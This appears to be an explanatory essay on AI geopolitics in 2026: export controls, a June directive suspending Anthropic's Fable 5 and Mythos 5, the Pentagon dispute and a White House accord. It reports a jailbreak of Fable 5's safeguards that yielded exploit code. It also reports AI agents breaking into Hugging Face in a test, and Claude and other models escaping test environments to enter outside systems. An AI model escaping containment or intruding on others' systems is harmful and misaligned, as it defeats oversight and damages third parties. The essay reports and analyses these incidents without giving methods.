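# Geopolitics and AI policy in the State of AI Report 2026

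## What the report is and how it treats geopolitics

The State of AI Report is a yearly review of artificial intelligence (AI) by Nathan Benaich, a venture capital investor. It first appeared in 2018, and the ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026. Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital, publishes it as a slide deck that anyone may download for free and reuse with credit. The 2026 edition has 244 pages, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary for Korean software developers. The 2025 edition had 313 pages and the 2024 edition had 213, according to the *State of AI Report* website.

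The report usually covers research, industry, politics, safety and predictions, according to Benaich's *State of AI Report*, a reference page of July 2026. For the new edition, Air Street built a companion site that regroups the slides under nine topics, including policy and geopolitics, and adds data tables. Benaich's first-person launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026* (2026), is the shortest statement of the whole argument. Geopolitics is a modest part of the essay. The subtitle of the version that first appeared, Benaich (2026), *The State of AI Report 2026*, lists AI that builds AI, physical AI, booming inference (running trained models for customers) and cyber risks, but doesn't mention governments.

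Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, and Benaich grades the previous year's forecasts himself (Fortune, 2024). Under the rules in Air Street Capital's *How Accurate Is the State of AI Report?* (2026), each forecast must include a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and its wording may not change after publication.

Few people produce the deck, though outside reviewers read drafts. Ian Hogarth was co-author until 2022. The reference page lists Benaich as the sole author since then, but the 2024 deck also lists Alex Chalmers, who had previously advised technology companies and investors on policy. In the summer of 2026, Benaich advertised for a research assistant to work on the new edition for about 30 days. The job paid up to $3,000 and included fact-checking.

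### From the chip to the user

Benaich's geopolitical argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the frontier labs that train them. He counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, as the three leading labs. Their models depend on a long supply chain, and governments can intervene at every stage, with tools and degrees of success that vary by stage.

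The supply chain starts with the companies that design AI chips, chiefly Nvidia in the United States. Nvidia has its chips made by manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a few suppliers, the best known being the Dutch company ASML. Governments intervene mostly through export controls, which are rules that forbid the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, or require a licence for it. The 2024 *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) lists several American cases. In late 2023, the US government extended its export controls to the A800 and H800, two Nvidia chips that had complied with its earlier limits. The Commerce Department then told American manufacturers to stop selling to the most advanced plant of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. When buyers tried to stockpile ahead of a deadline, officials also blocked shipments or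 pressed allies to block them. Governments can also subsidise factories at home, as the United States did with its CHIPS Act. By 2024, a TSMC plant was running in Arizona.

Data centres hold chips by the thousand. Compute means the chips and data-centre space that people use to train and run AI models. Much of it belongs to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. A data centre needs land, electricity and planning permission, so a town council can matter as much as a ministry. Benaich cites a count by Data Center Watch of at least 45 American projects, worth nearly $68 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026. National governments can pay for compute, speed up permits or put pressure on foreign partners. Benaich and Chalmers recount the case of G42, an AI holding company in the United Arab Emirates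 that has a partnership with OpenAI. Its stakes in Chinese technology companies alarmed American intelligence officials, and under pressure it sold the stakes and took $1.5 billion from Microsoft.

A lab then uses compute to train a model by setting the billions of numbers (parameters, or weights) that determine its answers. Governments have mostly regulated this stage through rules on testing and disclosure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required labs to notify the federal government and share safety-test results before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Chinese labs must test their models on tens of thousands of questions before release, largely to check how the models handle political subjects.

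The last topic is access. Most frontier models run only on their makers' servers or in a partner's cloud, and customers use them over the internet. The maker can cut off a customer, and a government with authority over the maker can order it to. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without the maker's servers. A government can forbid publication beforehand or forbid use on its own territory, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

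In 2026, for example, AI agents in an internal OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked it because of the attack code in its requests. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that no American supplier could switch off.

Controlling one stage does not give a country control of the next. A country may host a data centre but be unable to make the chips in it, and rent the models that run on them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which measures American, allied and Chinese strength at each layer, similarly concludes that middle powers will struggle to make a credible bid for technological sovereignty at some layers.

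### The geopolitical claims

In the launch essay the claims come in this order:

1. **Washington asserts control over frontier AI.** The US government holds neither shares in the labs nor control of their boards, yet it is deciding who may use their models and contesting how. Benaich's main example is the June directive, an export order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The other is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use.
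2. **Other countries discover their dependence.** The directive showed the rest of the world that the US government could withdraw a critical technology at once.
3. **States pay for domestic capacity.** This is sovereign AI, a state's effort to have chips, data centres or models that it controls or that sit on its territory. Benaich counts pledges of about $138 billion in selected programmes, notes that the buyers keep returning to Nvidia, and argues that a domestic data centre gives a country no control over the models inside it.
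4. **Labs debate pacing.** Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, by company choice, law or international agreement. For Benaich the open questions are who can require a pause, what permits a restart and how anyone verifies compliance.

Benaich introduces the first claim by noting that the term "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, has moved from industry talk into a White House executive order. A year earlier, Air Street Press (2025), the firm's newsletter, had called the term "provocative, undefined, and exciting" and declared the older goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) dead. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Benaich and Chalmers set a higher bar in 2024, requiring machines to match and then exceed human ability across all economically valuable tasks. Both terms are defined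 so loosely that a government's use of either is weak evidence of what it expects to happen.

The essay's passage on Washington and sovereignty omits China and chip controls. Chinese models appear elsewhere, in the Hugging Face story and the grading of an old forecast. The slides cover a wider range of topics than the essay, including South Korea's AI strategy, but the short version of the 2026 argument is about the United States and its customers. The rivalry with China was more prominent in earlier editions.

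### What the 2024 and 2025 editions held

Benaich (2024) concluded in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024* that American sanctions had done little to stop Chinese labs from building capable models. The labs used stockpiled chips, hardware that was still legal to export, smuggled chips and rented cloud capacity. Chinese chipmaking looked much weaker. Benaich and Chalmers cited a report that four in five of the Ascend 910B chips that SMIC made for Huawei were defective. They treated sovereign AI chiefly as a sales pitch. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was urging every government to build its own language model to preserve its national heritage, and they joked about his interest in selling the hardware. Public money was scarce. The European Union was giving start-ups grants of €250,000 with some computing time, and Britain had frozen a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh. India went further,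 offering to pay half the cost of a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia chips if private partners would help with the rest.

By October 2025 the tone had changed. Air Street Press called China "a credible and popular #2", with the United States still leading at the frontier. It reported that 40% of new model adaptations on Hugging Face were based on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also described China as far ahead in electricity, with more than 400 gigawatts of capacity added in 2024 compared with 41 in the United States. Governments, including the United Arab Emirates through its fund MGX, had begun "writing cheques to stay in the game". International cooperation on safety had declined. American officials had stopped attending meetings of the network of AI safety institutes, and pressure was growing to pause the EU's AI Act.

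The 2025 edition also covered the American plan to export a whole "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies. Benaich (2025) concludes in *State of AI Report 2025*, that edition's archive page, that a country could acquire its own data centres and still depend on foreign suppliers for the other layers.

In 2025 Benaich described a US government eager to sell AI abroad, and in 2026 he describes one that can switch it off. The two descriptions are compatible, since a customer who buys every layer from one country has the most to lose when that country withdraws a layer. The earlier editions also show that governments were already spending on sovereign programmes, and that Nvidia was already encouraging them, well before the June 2026 directive. The 2026 essay goes from the directive to the programmes within a few lines, so a reader could easily take the programmes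 for a response to it. The directive may have given governments a better reason to continue.

### Who is speaking

Air Street Capital invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in AI companies in the United States and Europe, in sectors that include security and defence. In the launch essay's passages on robotics and science, Benaich names five of his holdings and discloses the connection. The five include Wayve, a self-driving company in London, and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models.

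Benaich does not repeat the disclosure in the policy passage, where it would also be useful. There he recommends sustained spending on researchers, compute, energy and successive generations of models to build a credible European alternative. He may well be right, but a fund that owns parts of European AI companies stands to gain if governments agree. The firm has declared its position on China and defence. In an essay on Chinese AI, Air Street Press wrote that it had made no secret of its concerns about the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions, or of its belief that technology companies should contribute to national security. It added that these views did not make the questions about sanctions any simpler. The 2024 finding that sanctions had limited effect suggests that the firm does not base its conclusions on its politics.

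Air Street Capital's reference page, *About the State of AI*, calls the report independent, in contrast to vendor-sponsored reports, and states that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. That statement covers the report's funding but not the author's financial holdings. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them.

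Stanford's AI Index, the best-known university counterpart to the State of AI Report, also has industry ties. Quartz points out that its supporters include Google and OpenAI and that its authors include employees of AI companies. Like the State of AI Report, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a small number of countries hold most advanced model development and large-scale compute while more governments pursue sovereign AI. This agreement is some evidence for the finding, though both reviews may draw on the same public announcements.

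A yearly review by an investor can show what a well-connected observer thought important in October 2026 and lead readers to the documents, but it is weaker as measurement. Benaich picks his material, and the 2024 deck describes itself as "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen", so adding up the programmes he selected does not give an estimate of what all states spend. PyTorchKR observed that almost every paragraph on the companion site includes a warning about what a number leaves out, for instance that national pledges are not money spent. PyTorchKR's summary also marks the report's opinions separately from its reported facts, because the report contains so much first-person opinion.

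Testing the four claims therefore requires evidence from outside the deck, all of it imperfect. Orders and laws show what a government may demand, and its later conduct shows how far it will go. Comparisons of American and Chinese models depend on the test used. Chip and trade figures omit smuggled goods, and budget counts tend to combine what was promised with what was delivered. Forecasts can be checked publicly against events, and by Air Street Capital's own grading, geopolitics is among the subjects on which Benaich's forecasts have failed most often. Press coverage is useful mainly as a record of how readers received the argument, since repeating a claim from the launch essay does not confirm it.

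## Two disputes over who may use American models

Both of Benaich's examples of the US government asserting control over frontier AI involve Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Between January and March 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. The second example, a directive in June, matters more to the rest of Benaich's argument because it cut off customers in other countries.

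### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The two products share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

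Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

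Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the text. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, can use one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

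*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The second fits the order poorly, since Lutnick barred foreigners of all nationalities.

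Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" in the regulations covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a bank in Paris and also to Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that this kind of control can lock out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem. His article, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is the most balanced early account of the dispute.

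Anthropic shut the models down for everyone within hours because the order was already in force and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a shutdown for all users. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, described the bypass as a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and warned that applying the same standard to all frontier labs would essentially halt their new releases. It later reported that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

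Rozenshtein also relays a different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for the assessment work. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

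Anthropic's test results are the more specific evidence, though Anthropic ran the tests and had a product to defend. If the results are right, an attacker could get anything the demonstrated exploit provided from models still on sale. The government could still have some reason to worry, because Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, and an official who saw one safeguard fail could reasonably wonder what a better bypass would release. But Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter, and Kessler gave the committee a conclusion without the analysis behind it.

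### Why access is harder to define than a shipment

Officials can stop a chip at the border, but once a buyer abroad has installed it, it keeps working whatever Washington decides next. Chip controls therefore mainly affect future supply.

A hosted model stays on its maker's servers, so a government that controls access can cut off existing customers as well as new ones, and can do so in an evening. There are no physical goods to smuggle, although a foreigner might still borrow an American's account. It is harder to determine which users are foreign. A chip exporter knows its buyer's name and address, but Anthropic served a vast public and did not know its users' citizenship.

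Chips are the easier legal case, because everyone agrees that shipping them abroad is an export. For knowledge, American law has the "deemed export" rule, which applies when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's order assumed that letting a foreigner use a model counts as such a release.

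BIS had taken the opposite view of similar services for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the bureau's website, it held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to the Harvard essay, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not count as release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which its supporters presumably thought the bureau lacked.

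Commerce could answer in two ways. The first is that access allows distillation, in which a rival slowly copies the technology by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay doubts that this would be enough, because people can also reconstruct source code, with effort, from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. The second answer, from Rozenshtein, is that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That argument could justify controlling dangerous outputs, but it is a weaker basis for banning every foreigner from asking the model anything.

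Rozenshtein judged the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it uncertain. Both described it as novel. BIS had used the same type of letter to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no one had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the case was no longer urgent.

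### What changed before 1 July

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, members of Congress asked what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether developers other than Anthropic had received similar letters. The controls ended before Commerce had published any general criteria, and the terms came out of private talks.

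On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter, which let named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him explaining that talks had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for releases. Fable 5 still required a licence until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Mythos 5 had returned to some American organisations, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners.

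Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That finding is odd given the emergency order, but it comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI.

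Anthropic's promises may matter more than the classifier. The company agreed to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to notify them of serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and compute for government testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses.

An executive order of 2 June had already asked labs to voluntarily share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. When asked in July how officials could bring the next lab forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire, although no law requires such approval. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that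 the government asked OpenAI in the same weeks to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed without an export order, which suggests that after June a request could be enough. This supports Benaich's claim about control better than the directive alone does.

### Reactions abroad

European officials responded over the weekend. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that the Commission was studying the effects on European users (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called Europe an economic opportunity and "not a security risk" (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The liberal group in the European Parliament condemned the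 decision. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, saw it as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, in a note introduced by its *Dependence Day?* (2026).

Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph report in which one unnamed source gave the request "zero chance". Officials indicated that any relief would probably be worldwide. They were right about Fable 5, and Britain regained access at the same time as everyone else.

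The European Union also had to negotiate with the White House over access to a private company's product, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies that lost access, but also says that ENISA had still been in talks to obtain it. The second version fits later events better, because ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

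Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two months after the June controls ended, without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing beforehand. ENISA did not have it either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. A foreign government can therefore lose access because a lab chooses to withhold a model or because Washington orders it to, but Benaich's account in the launch essay covers only the order.

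In February, before the directive, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described countries that were already hedging against the chance that the United States would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. The United States restricted access in June, and Europeans then disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that some researchers called for heavy joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A trade agreement with the United States might have helped on 12 June, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped much, because the company could not have honoured it without breaking American law.

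### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

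*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, takes its sequence of events from the later appeals court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

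On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk and to ban defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he made a formal finding under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

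The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is so, the clauses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was about who had the authority to set the limits. The meaning of "any lawful use" also changes with the law and the government's reading of it, while a contract clause stays the same until both parties change it.

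### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the measures in a federal trial court in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in a temporary order on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's finding. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military supply during a conflict.

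Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers the risk label, the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Lin called the record the government had submitted to justify these measures "slim". She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position in the contract talks, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else, which *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats as the centre of the decision.

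Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the parties had argued over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation then under way. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a security risk. He held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

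The rulings concern different legal instruments, so both can stand for now. Together they would let civilian agencies buy Claude and let Pentagon contractors deal with Anthropic in their other business, but keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on those systems. The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive, because Lin saw punishment and Katsas saw a purchasing decision.

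On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this forecast on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The September judgment remained in force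 going into December 2026.

### What each party can reasonably demand

The government's best argument about the Pentagon contract is that an army can't plan around a tool that may refuse a lawful task because its maker disapproves. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But his *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI should not also keep control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also raised the technical concern that a model is a black box and may not work as the government wants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

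The argument for the June directive is that officials would be negligent to wait for a year of rulemaking if a product sold worldwide could help strangers break into hospitals or power grids, and that the seller is a poor judge of its own product's safety. Anthropic partly agrees. It has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It says the June directive was none of these.

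Anthropic's position is strongest where the government went beyond its role as a customer. Any buyer may reject a seller's terms, and the Pentagon could have given up the contract. Telling contractors to drop Anthropic even in unrelated work did nothing to make military systems more reliable. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend, because contractors do build Claude into systems the Pentagon uses. But if holding to a contract term can make a company a security risk, every supplier has to wonder which of its own terms might do so. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raises that worry. The uncertainty is real, though the group's members would also like fewer such risks.

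Foreign customers lost a service they had paid for, with no notice and no one to appeal to, though they had broken no rule and had no part in the dispute. Some of them were using it for defence. Axios reported that the withdrawal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, even though the measure was meant to reduce the danger of cyberattacks. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, calls the American approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Customers could plan around a stable rule, even a strict one, but not around an order that arrived on a Friday evening and was lifted 18 days later.

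### "With immediate effect"

Benaich concludes from the directive that Washington could withdraw access to critical technology "with immediate effect". He is right about the speed, since the letter arrived late in the afternoon and both models were offline within hours. Anthropic chose to shut them down worldwide, but this doesn't affect his point, because foreign customers would have lost access even if the company could have perfectly separated them from its other users.

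"Critical" is more doubtful. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been on the market for three days, and few organisations can have rebuilt their work around them in that time. Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest of Anthropic's range remained available, so most customers lost only an improvement. The Pentagon's timetable gives a better idea of what losing an established model would involve. When it decided to remove Claude, which it had used since 2024, it allowed up to 180 days, whereas a foreign hospital or ministry in the same position would have lost access the same evening.

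The power also has limits that the launch essay leaves out. It depends on the lab complying, as Anthropic did at once while objecting, and on a reading of export law that BIS had previously rejected for cloud software. It does not extend to downloaded open-weight models. Rozenshtein thought that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that this gave the government a reason to settle quickly.

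The Pentagon dispute adds little support to the claim about withdrawal, because the government was giving up a technology and the supplier's conditions threatened to limit the government's use of it. The dispute better supports Benaich's other point, that developers and governments are disputing who sets the limits on use.

Two cases show that the US government can do these things, but they are no basis for estimating how often it will. Both concern one company, which was already in a bitter public quarrel with the administration. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. A lab on better terms with the White House might never receive such an order, or might comply before one was necessary, as OpenAI did. The cases also don't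 show which countries are most exposed. Lutnick's order treated Britain and China alike, so it is not an example of Washington using access to pressure a particular government, although the same method could be used that way. The number of orders is also uncertain, because "is informed" letters are private. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it.

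## Orders, laws and summit statements

The June directive threatened prosecution, but it was a private letter to one company. The texts governments published in 2026 cover far more people and mostly require less of them. President Trump signed two of the best known on 29 September, an executive order and an accord with six companies. Neither puts a new legal duty on an AI developer. The European Union has the strongest written powers over frontier models and is reportedly about to use them against OpenAI and Anthropic. China and Britain have so far announced plans.

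### The order that names superintelligence

Benaich introduces his claim about government control with the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), or Executive Order 14434. In it, Trump told federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the instruction covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

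The range of technology covered also stays the same. Trump borrowed the existing definition of AI in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. In American official documents, "super intelligence" therefore now includes ordinary software such as spam filters, which is far less capable than what people in the industry usually mean by the term.

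One clause could eventually have legal effect. It gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to submit draft legislation defining the new term, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley expects the proposal to touch the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise federal work on AI standards and research. A wider or narrower definition could change what those laws cover. Until Congress acts, companies have a smaller problem, which Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes for privacy and compliance staff. Agencies may write "SI" while statutes, contracts and company policies keep "AI", and the two terms may not match in every legal setting.

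*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump proposed the name at the UN General Assembly a week before the order, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

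Nothing in that history suggests officials had studied how capable models were becoming. The order also gives the government no power over any model, so it does not support Benaich's claim about control. He needs the June directive, or other evidence of what Washington asks of the labs, to support that claim.

### What Washington asks of the labs

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on the same day as the order, concerns the models themselves. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the terms described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, and should stop them from breaking into other systems.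 An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems found.

The clause on break-ins followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

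A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, although according to the text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

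The New York Times gave a reason for doubt the same day, reporting that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings would also reach an outside auditor and independent directors, which is an improvement. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and nobody outside the company gains the power to stop it.

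Trump's order of 2 June on early access to frontier models also relies on labs' voluntary cooperation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. Agencies had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump also told the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime, which exposes hackers to existing criminal penalties but doesn't target labs. The Research Service notes that some tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order. Biden's reporting rules, however, were compulsory.

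The June directive gives such requests more force than their wording implies. This gives officials real control, but they exercise it at their own discretion rather than under a rule that a lab could consult in advance.

### Washington against the states

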